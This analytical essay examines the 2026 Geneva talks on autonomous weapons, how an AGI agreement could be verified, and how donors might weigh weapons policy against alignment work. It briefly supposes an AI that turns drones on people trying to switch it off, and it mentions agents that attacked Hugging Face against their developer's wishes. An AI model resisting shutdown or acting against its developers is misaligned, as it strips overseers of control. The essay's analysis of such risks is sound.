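Most countries wanted to go further. By August, more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. In October, 163 countries voted in the UN First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

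This majority is large but has hardly grown. In 2024, the same committee voted 161 to 3 for a resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the next year's vote as 156 to 5. The full General Assembly then adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

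The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). At first, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted to finish in one year.

The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so he is not neutral. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, somebody had proposed an alternative for each of the important words in the draft, including "negotiate" and "protocol". On Friday afternoon the draft provided for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight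 the majority settled for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3.30 the draft no longer contained either. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts now have two years to write it. They may also recommend its legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. In August, ICRC (2026) had asked for any binding agreement to prohibit autonomous weapons that target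 people directly, but the conference did not promise any prohibitions.

Accounts of where other countries stood are confusing. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*, lists European and NATO countries, China and Iran among those that supported or were open to a new protocol, but then lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. This may be partly because the French delegate in September was willing to negotiate an instrument but would also accept less if that was what everybody could agree on.

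### Did the trial run work?

Aguirre called autonomous weapons the easiest opportunity for military powers to cooperate on AI. Six years later, those powers have no binding rule on the weapons and can't agree to use the word "negotiate". If Aguirre was right, the prospects for an AGI treaty look poor.

But Russia, which did most to weaken the text, matters much less for AGI than for drones. It makes and uses large numbers of armed drones, but it does not build the most capable AI systems. An agreement on AGI would first have to include the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and they could make one without asking the other 126 members of the CCW. According to Antena 3, American officials said in Geneva that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week. Antena 3 also reported that diplomats saw the Americans as looking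 for a compromise but accused the Russians of deliberate obstruction.

The American position is still a bad sign. The United States did not want binding rules even for weapons that dozens of countries can build, and it might be less willing to accept them for a technology in which it leads. It has also opposed gentler measures, voting in November 2025 against a general UN resolution on military AI that passed by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

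Bogosian's prediction has held up fairly well. Drones became far more useful after 2022, and an agreement is no closer than he expected. But Russia and the United States helped block negotiations in 2021, before the war in Ukraine showed what small drones could do, so the usefulness of drones in that war can't fully explain the lack of an agreement.

Campaigners may now try to write a treaty without the countries that object. Human Rights Watch has recommended this route since 2021, because it produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could help limit autonomous weapons, since its members would stop buying them and might shame others into restraint. It would be a much weaker model for AGI, because a ban that the United States and China had not joined would leave the main developers free to continue, and everyone else would share the consequences.

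In the talks on autonomous weapons, officials from rival armies spent weeks discussing what it means for a person to control a machine, and they agreed on some of the answer. Future negotiators on AGI could reuse some of that work. The fear that a bad treaty would use up goodwill remains untested, because there is no treaty.

A reader of Aguirre's essay pointed out that rivals don't end an arms race just by recognising that they would all be better off without it. They also need a way to check that the others have stopped.

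### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors of autonomous weapons would mostly have to check software, since an autonomous drone can look the same as a piloted one. They could check a random sample instead of every drone. If one drone in a hundred carried forbidden software, inspectors who examined 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the owner could remove the software before the visit and reinstall it the next day.

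Checking how armies use autonomous weapons is also hard. Investigators learned what the Russian Molniya drones could do because the computers in the wreckage were unencrypted. An army that wanted to hide a violation would encrypt its drones' computers. A treaty could require each weapon to keep a sealed record of who approved an attack, but the army would hold the records and be reluctant to show them to anyone during a war.

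AGI would be harder to hide at the start, because training the most capable models takes a lot of specialised hardware. Suppose a training run needs 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and one chip does 10<sup>15</sup> a second. Ten thousand chips working perfectly would need nearly four months. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would draw about 10 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes. Few factories can make such chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and check later that they are where their owners say they are.

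Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre without learning whether they are training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. They might ask a developer to save copies of the model at several stages and then rerun a short stretch of the training to confirm that the records are genuine, but the developer would have to trust them with its most valuable secrets. Better methods could also reduce the computing that a given model needs, so a limit that was strict one year might be useless a few years later.

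Inspectors lose this advantage once training is over, because a finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training. Inspectors would then need to know who has the files, what the model is allowed to do without human approval, and whether anyone has retrained it.

| What inspectors check | Autonomous weapons | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cheap drones from many factories, often identical to piloted ones | Costly chips from a few factories, mostly in large data centres |
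| Software | A program that an army can install or remove quickly | A training run that takes months, though its purpose is hard to see from outside |
| Use | Attacks in a war zone, perhaps with no records | Copies of a model that may run in many places at once |
| Best time to inspect | During testing and purchase, before a war | Before and during training |

Checking compliance with an AGI agreement would have more in common with nuclear inspections, which keep track of scarce uranium and plutonium, than with monitoring drones. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectors of its own, so even a binding protocol might give governments little practice at checking compliance, which is likely to be the hardest part of an AGI agreement, though their experience of negotiating would carry over better.

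### Rules that would help with both

Some narrower measures, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, would reduce the risks from military AI today and from AGI later. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this principle in November 2024, but their brief statement included no way to verify compliance. The promise is still useful because it gives officers in both countries a reason to refuse a system that would break it. Human control would also make it harder for an AGI to start a nuclear war by taking over one computer network, but it would not stop an AGI that took power without violence.

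A wider agreement has proved difficult. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. The full Assembly later adopted it by 118 to 9. A UN press release lists France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, though France has promised to keep humans in control of its own nuclear weapons. Some nuclear powers evidently accept the principle but don't want other countries to help decide how they apply it.

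Armies could also make their AI harder to steal or corrupt. A weapon could be designed to start only if its software matched the version its owners had tested, and changing that software could require approval from several people in different offices. These precautions would obstruct an enemy hacker today, and might later obstruct an AGI trying to capture a drone fleet or a general trying to make the fleet loyal to himself. Armies have their own reasons to adopt them, so they don't need to wait for a treaty. In the 1960s American officials spoke publicly about the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would copy the idea.

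The new talks in Geneva could contribute a rule about systems that change after their owners have tested them. If a weapon can alter the parameters of its own mission, an earlier test may be of little use in predicting what it will do. AI developers face a similar problem when they retrain a model that has passed its safety tests. The American and French delegations both named the review of modified systems as unfinished work, so the experts might agree on such a rule by 2028 even if they never settle whether it is binding.

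## Do autonomous weapons count as AGI risk, and how should effort be divided?

Donors and diplomats have to decide how much of their limited money and time to devote to the issue of autonomous weapons. They often start by arguing about whether the weapons are part of AGI risk. Two people can disagree about this even if they expect the same events, because they define AGI risk differently.

### Four ways to count

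People who define AGI risk by technology include any catastrophe that involves AI. People who define it by actor include only catastrophes in which an AI seeks power for itself. People who define it by outcome include any permanent disempowerment of humanity, whether an AI or a dictator causes it. Someone could instead count only the counterfactual share, which is the part of the risk that would disappear if autonomous weapons did not exist.

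Four hypothetical disasters show how much these rules differ. A government releases 200,000 drones over a rebel city and kills 100,000 people. Armed boats from two rival navies start a battle that nobody ordered, and it grows into a nuclear war. A president uses robot troops to stay in power after losing an election. An AI turns an army's drones on the people trying to switch it off, then takes over the world.

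| Disaster | By technology | By actor | By outcome | By counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone massacre | Counts | Does not count | Does not count if the rest of humanity recovers | Close to zero |
| Accidental war | Counts | Does not count | Counts only if the survivors never recover | Small, and only if the war makes an AGI catastrophe more likely |
| Coup with robot troops | Counts | Does not count | Counts only if the regime becomes permanent and worldwide | Large if human soldiers would have refused |
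| AI takeover with military drones | Counts | Counts | Counts | Anything from zero to nearly all, depending on whether the AI had another way to win |

Counting risks by the technology involved makes sense for a regulator responsible for all AI, but it would include a war in which AI only scheduled supply trucks.

Counting by actor makes sense for alignment researchers, because success in their work could prevent the takeover but might do nothing about the other three disasters. Its weakness is that it excludes catastrophes in which a person directs the AI. If a general used an AI with no ambitions of its own to conquer the world, most people would lose as much as they would to a rebellious AI. The distinction is still useful in practice, because police and restrictions on access might stop the general, whereas making an AI safe is a technical problem.

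Counting by outcome would include the general, but nobody can tell at the time whether a loss of power is permanent. The Soviet Union, for example, looked permanent to many people a few years before it collapsed.

The counterfactual share is the only one of the four that measures how much the weapons matter, but calculating it requires first deciding which outcomes to include in the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI takeover is 8 per cent and the chance of a permanent human dictatorship built on AI is 2 per cent. Getting rid of autonomous weapons would cut the first by 0.2 percentage points and the second by 1 point. Someone who counts by actor includes only the AI takeover and puts the weapons' share at 2.5 per cent (0.2 out of 8), while someone who counts by outcome includes both and puts it at 12 per cent (1.2 out of 10). The second share is almost five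 times the first, even though both people agree on the probabilities.

### Where published taxonomies put the weapons

Researchers who classify AI risks have put autonomous weapons in several different categories. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only events that kill all or almost all humans, and sort them by who meant to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Someone who meant to kill only part of the population still counts as intending to kill.

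They classify drone warfare under risks from states and describe a scenario for how it could end. In their scenario, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, so countries trade less and have less to lose from a war. Drones replace soldiers, and AI takes command of fleets of tens of millions because humans can't coordinate so many. Leaders who want to look tough program "red lines" into the fleets. A small violation triggers an excessive counterattack, which crosses another red line. Any leader who tries to reverse the process looks weak. The machines keep fighting even as people die.

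Critch and Tsimerman call this war intentional because governments built the fleets to kill, though most people would call it accidental, since nobody wanted a world war. Autonomous weapons are central to the catastrophe, but it would not count as AGI risk if classified by actor, because no AI in the story seeks power. In another of their stories, which belongs under institutions, robotics companies are fighting their own governments, and one company releases drones carrying germs, which cause the deaths.

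The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview of misuse sorts catastrophes by outcome. Armies wiping out humanity with drones would come under "War", terrorists doing the same under "Decay" (changes that make civilisation more fragile), and a dictatorship using drones to conquer the world under "Totalitarianism". The overview leaves out AI takeover, so it doesn't cover an AI seizing the drones.

The overview treats war as the biggest threat among its categories, with high severity and moderate plausibility, although it describes its scores as first intuitions. It also draws on a 2019 survey that asked AI risk researchers how likely they thought different AI catastrophes were. The median answers put about 40 per cent of the probability on war, misuse and "other" scenarios, so even these researchers did not think the risk came only from AI seeking power. Their confidence in their estimates was low,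 with a median of 2 out of 7.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by cause. They put autonomous weapons under misuse, along with engineered diseases and cyberattacks, and treat misalignment, which covers AI that pursues the wrong goals, as a separate category. A coup with robot troops could also fit under concentration of power, which they class as a "systemic" risk. They warn that most real cases will combine categories, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into any one category.

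In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) give the most sceptical classification. They call an existential risk direct only if it can reach everyone, and conclude that autonomous weapons are at most an indirect one. The weapons might make war easier to start, but extinction would then need a long chain of further events, such as failing states and mass murder. Nuclear weapons are similar in this respect, and Vold and Harris were looking for dangers that are new to AI.

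Vold and Harris also consider AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's worry that killer drones might somehow learn to act independently of their controllers and destroy humanity. They think the argument depends on how this would happen. If a hacker took over the drones, the problem would be a malicious person. If a fault caused the software to improve itself rapidly and develop hostile goals, the problem would be the familiar one of controlling a superintelligence. In either case, the fact that the software started out in a drone adds little to the argument.

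This is a good reason not to list killer drones as a separate kind of AGI catastrophe, but a weaker reason to ignore them. A danger does not have to be new to deserve funding, and Vold and Harris call the risks of these weapons extremely important. Their argument also does not rule out a hostile AI that could win only if it had drones to hijack.

Looser uses of the word "existential" add to the confusion. The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon*, an encyclopaedia entry on a site for effective altruists, has "Existential risk" as its parent topic, and its related entries include AI risk, armed conflict, terrorism and near-term AI ethics. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other campaign groups, Verity Coyle refers to the "existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems". The specific harms in the statement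 are unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible. These are serious harms to civilians, but none is an existential catastrophe in the sense researchers use.

### Counting the same danger twice

Overlapping categories can make the total risk look too large. An AI might take over by provoking a war between the United States and China, and an analyst could count that event under both "war" and "takeover". If the risk of war is 3 per cent and the risk of takeover is 5 per cent, and both figures include the same 1 per cent, the total is 7 per cent, not 8.

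Critch and Tsimerman avoid this by putting each event in the first category it matches. This gives the right total, but the size of each category depends on the order of the list. Their list puts states before AI, so if an AI tricked two governments into exterminating each other's people, the disaster would count as killing by states. A donor who looked only at the last category to decide how much to spend on alignment would miss it.

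Counterfactual shares can overlap too. Suppose a dictator needs both robot troops and mass surveillance to stay in power. The regime would fail if it lost either one, so each has a counterfactual share of 100 per cent. A disarmament campaigner and a privacy campaigner can both correctly claim that their work would prevent the dictatorship, but a donor who adds up their claims will count the same benefit twice.

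The opposite mistake is to leave a danger out of the count. If an AI could win with either drones or a virus, removing only one would not stop it, so each has a counterfactual share of zero. Removing both would stop it. Autonomous weapons can therefore be worth controlling as part of a larger plan even if their own share is small, provided that somebody is also working on the rest of the plan.

### A simple model of priorities

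A donor can estimate how much a weapons policy reduces AGI risk by multiplying three numbers: the total AGI risk, the share of that risk that would not exist without the weapons, and the fraction of that share the policy removes. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose the total risk that AGI disempowers humanity is 10 per cent, and autonomous weapons account for 5 per cent of that risk, or 0.5 percentage points. A policy that removes a tenth of the weapons' share would reduce the total risk by 0.05 percentage points. Alignment work that cuts the total risk by a hundredth, from 10 to 9.9 per cent, would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, twice as much.

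| Counterfactual share of autonomous weapons | Gain from removing a tenth of the share | Gain from alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 30% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The two policies yield equal gains at a share of 10 per cent, whatever the total risk, because the total risk multiplies both gains equally. People who agree about the share and care only about AGI risk should therefore rank the policies in the same order, even if one thinks AGI is very dangerous and another thinks it is almost safe.

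The break-even point depends on how effective each policy is. A treaty on cheap drones that any country can build might remove less than a tenth of the danger. If it removed only a fiftieth, the share would have to be 50 per cent for the treaty to match the alignment work. The 1 per cent figure for alignment is just as uncertain, because nobody knows how much a given research programme reduces the risk.

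Nobody knows the share either, but a donor needs only its average. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the share is 1 per cent, because AGI will be clever enough to win without drones, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 40 per cent, because AGI will spend years at a level where it needs them. The average is then 4.9 per cent, with 4 points coming from the less likely possibility. A donor who assumed the share was 1 per cent would undervalue work on the weapons by a factor of about five.

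### What it costs and whether it works

Work that yields a smaller gain may still be the better use of money if it costs less. In the hypothetical case in the next table, a weapons policy costs $10 million and has a 20 per cent chance of success, while the alignment work costs $100 million and has a 50 per cent chance. The counterfactual share is still 5 per cent.

| | Weapons policy | Alignment work |
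|---|---|---|
| Gain if it succeeds | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |
| Chance of success | 20% | 50% |
| Expected gain | 0.01 points | 0.05 points |
| Cost | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expected gain per $10 million | 0.01 points | 0.005 points |

The alignment work now prevents five times as much risk in total, but the weapons policy prevents twice as much per dollar. If the policy's chance of success fell from 20 to 10 per cent, they would prevent the same amount per dollar. An estimate of 20 per cent seems optimistic for a treaty that the main military powers would obey, given that the Geneva conference put off any decision on binding rules. It might be reasonable for a more modest goal, such as persuading one army to require several people's approval before its drones can fire.

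The chance of success should also count only cases where the donor's money changes the outcome. A treaty that governments would have signed anyway is not a reason to fund a campaign for it.

Money usually does more good in a field that has little of it. *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that philanthropic funding for nuclear security fell from $50 million to $30 million a year. AI safety receives hundreds of millions. If every doubling of a field's budget did the same amount of good, an extra million dollars would do ten times as much in a field with $30 million as in one with $300 million. This favours work on nuclear stability, including the effects of military AI on it. But the post acknowledges that a full comparison would include government money. A neglected field may also be one where little can be done.

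Diplomats' time is scarce as well. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief regretted that procedural disagreements had stopped the Geneva conference from reviewing how members carry out the existing convention, even though conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing.

### Deaths that have nothing to do with AGI

So far the model gives a weapons policy no credit for preventing ordinary wars and massacres. Adding them can change the answer.

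If an AGI catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a weapons policy that lowered its chance by 0.05 percentage points would save four million lives on average, and alignment work that lowered it by 0.1 points would save eight million. Leaving cost aside again, the weapons policy could match the alignment work if it also made nuclear war slightly less likely. If such a war would kill four billion people, lowering its chance from 11 to 10.9 per cent would save another four million lives on average.

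The policy would do exactly this if it removed a tenth of the increase in risk and autonomous weapons raised the chance of nuclear war from 10 to 11 per cent, as in Aguirre's illustration in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. If the weapons raised the chance by only a hundredth, from 10 to 10.1 per cent, the policy would save 400,000 lives from nuclear war and the alignment work would still save many more.

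Once the model includes other deaths, the size of AGI risk matters. If the total risk is 1 per cent, the alignment work's lead shrinks from four million lives to 400,000, and even a small effect on nuclear war could outweigh it. If the risk is 50 per cent, the lead grows to 20 million.

The answer also depends on whether future people count. Someone who thinks extinction would prevent a hundred future lives for every person alive today would value the lead at about 400 million lives. A nuclear war that left survivors who could rebuild would not prevent most of those lives, so reducing its chance would matter much less by comparison. This may explain some of the disagreement between people who work on existential risk and people who work on disarmament.

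The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is often critical of the industry, thinks the usual priorities are backward. Its *Safety and War* calls the AI safety conversation "silent on arguably the most high-stake risks", meaning military AI, and describes the existential risks of military AI as "very real and present". "Silent" is too strong, since Aguirre, Founders Pledge and others have written about military AI at length, and no weapon now in use has come close to causing an existential catastrophe. The institute wants armies to show that their present systems are safe, partly because future autonomous weapons may build on them. That demand doesn't depend on either claim, and meeting it would protect civilians whether or not AGI ever arrives.

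### Will a treaty arrive in time?

After the conference, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer told the Los Angeles Times that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The experts in Geneva have until 2028 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons. If it becomes a binding protocol, governments will still have to accept it one by one. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers was adopted in 1995 and took effect almost three years later, in 1998. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031, and only for the countries that joined.

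Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 fall on both sides of that date. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from its superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

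Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than being weakly general. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Neither set of dates is a forecast of when an AI could take over, which could happen before it mastered every profession or long afterwards.

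If a donor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the critical period will end before a treaty takes effect, the treaty can help only in the other 60 per cent of cases. In the simple model, its gain falls from 0.05 to 0.03 points, and the break-even share rises from 10 to about 17 per cent. If the donor is sure that AGI will come in 2028, the treaty does nothing to reduce AGI risk, though it might still save people from ordinary wars if humanity survives until it takes effect.

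If AGI arrives in 2050, a treaty would have almost twenty years to work. Armies might have far more autonomous weapons by then, so the share could also be larger. But countries would have more time to break the treaty or leave it, and rules written for drones in 2028 might barely apply to the weapons of 2050.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon count against slow alignment research too. If AGI may be two years away, a donor has reason to prefer any work that produces results quickly. This might include testing models that companies are about to release or fitting an army's existing drones with controls that one commander can't override, since neither requires 128 countries to agree.

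There is a case for acting early on autonomous weapons, whenever AGI arrives. The campaigners who signed Human Rights Watch's statement want rules before armies come to depend on these systems. It is easier to persuade an army not to buy a weapon than to give up one it has trained with for ten years.

### What funders and campaigners have chosen

The Future of Life Institute works on both autonomous weapons and the risk that AGI disempowers humanity. Its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a New York forum that the institute sponsored with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Ministers and UN officials there called for talks on a binding treaty to start in November. When the Geneva conference fell short of this, the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, complained that states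 had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", the Los Angeles Times reported.

The institute also grades AI companies on their plans for controlling future AI. In summer 2025, none scored above a D for existential safety, according to Grey and Segerie. An organisation that does both kinds of work doesn't have to decide whether autonomous weapons count as AGI risk, but it still has to divide its budget.

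Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, agrees that the weapons matter but prefers a different remedy. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* calls them a "threat multiplier" that could raise the risks of great-power war, nuclear war and AGI by speeding up decisions, leading people to trust machines too much, and starting a military competition that weakens AI safety. The report contrasts "flashy" problems such as killer robots with "boring" ones that receive less attention. Ruhl's EA Forum version, *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), adds that killer robots also get more funding.

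Founders Pledge therefore advises donors not to concentrate on a legally binding ban. It recommends research on escalation risks, as well as confidence-building measures, which are modest steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. In one successful example from the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships. Founders Pledge would start with the few countries most likely to build autonomous weapons, possibly in talks between two of them at a time.

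The Geneva conference partly supports this advice, since Russia could weaken a text that most countries wanted. But two great powers could easily abandon a measure they adopted voluntarily, and it would do little for civilians in countries that buy the drones later.

In 2026 Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* revisited the report four years later. The report had cited a Metaculus forecast about whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate somebody by 2025, and none did. It had also cited Aguirre's estimate of $400 a death, while the 2026 article finds that Ukraine's drones kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. People still pilot most of those drones, so the figure doesn't show that autonomy lowers the cost. The article also reports that Metaculus forecasters see a 75 per cent chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict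 before 2035. That would be far fewer deaths than in a nuclear war, but it is far more likely to happen.

Founders Pledge is proud of having funded talks on AI between Americans and Chinese before Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The money pays for things like conference rooms, coffee and professors' time. No one can know whether the two presidents would have agreed without these talks, but the talks cost little compared with almost anything else that affects nuclear policy.

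Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave only $1.67 million to ten grantees in 2025, an average of $167,000 each, according to the *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025). That money had to cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI, so military AI could have received only part of it. The weapons policy in the model would cost six times the fund's budget for the year.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large global problems, puts more emphasis on power-seeking AI than on autonomous weapons. It has treated the weapons mainly as one way AI could make war between great powers worse. This is close to counting by actor, with the weapons as a risk factor. The emphasis suits someone who could work on either problem equally well, but many people can't. A former arms-control negotiator may achieve a great deal in Geneva and nothing in an alignment lab,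 and the reverse is likely for a machine-learning researcher. The model compares dollars, which anyone can move from one cause to the other, so it is less useful for deciding how such people should spend their careers.

### Do killer robots help people to understand AGI?

Campaigners also have to decide whether to discuss the two dangers together. Vold and Harris think Hollywood has largely misrepresented what worries scholars by focusing on conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity. A person who expects robot soldiers may see no danger in software that runs a company's accounts. Others may dismiss AGI risk as science fiction, or assume that a ban on killer robots would solve it. Christiano played down robot armies for a similar reason.

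The term "killer robots" is also misleading about what the weapons look like. The Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia looks more like a large model aeroplane than the robot soldier that, as Anews points out, the term may bring to mind.

But people who hear that AI might cause human extinction often ask how, and an abstract answer about goals and power rarely satisfies them. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their stories for this reason. They argue that a society can't prevent a danger until enough people know that others also find it plausible. Someone who believes in the danger may keep quiet because raising it sounds fantastical. Robots or drones appear in several of their stories, and a machine that nobody can call back is easy to imagine.

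If the investigators are right, the drone in Zaporizhzhia chose the kind of target that its makers had trained it to recognise. It shows what can go wrong when people hand over a decision, but it is a poor example of an AI pursuing its own aims. The attack on Hugging Face is a better one, because hundreds of agents with no physical bodies did something that their developer had tried to prevent. Campaigners had no example like it in 2020, so they had more reason then to use weapons to illustrate the risk.

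Both sides are guessing about how audiences react, and a fairly cheap experiment could help settle the question. Researchers could tell one group of people about the drone and another about the agents, then ask both groups what would make an AI takeover less likely. If most of the first group suggested banning drones and most of the second suggested controls on the AI itself, critics of robot imagery would have good evidence that it leads people to favor the wrong remedy.
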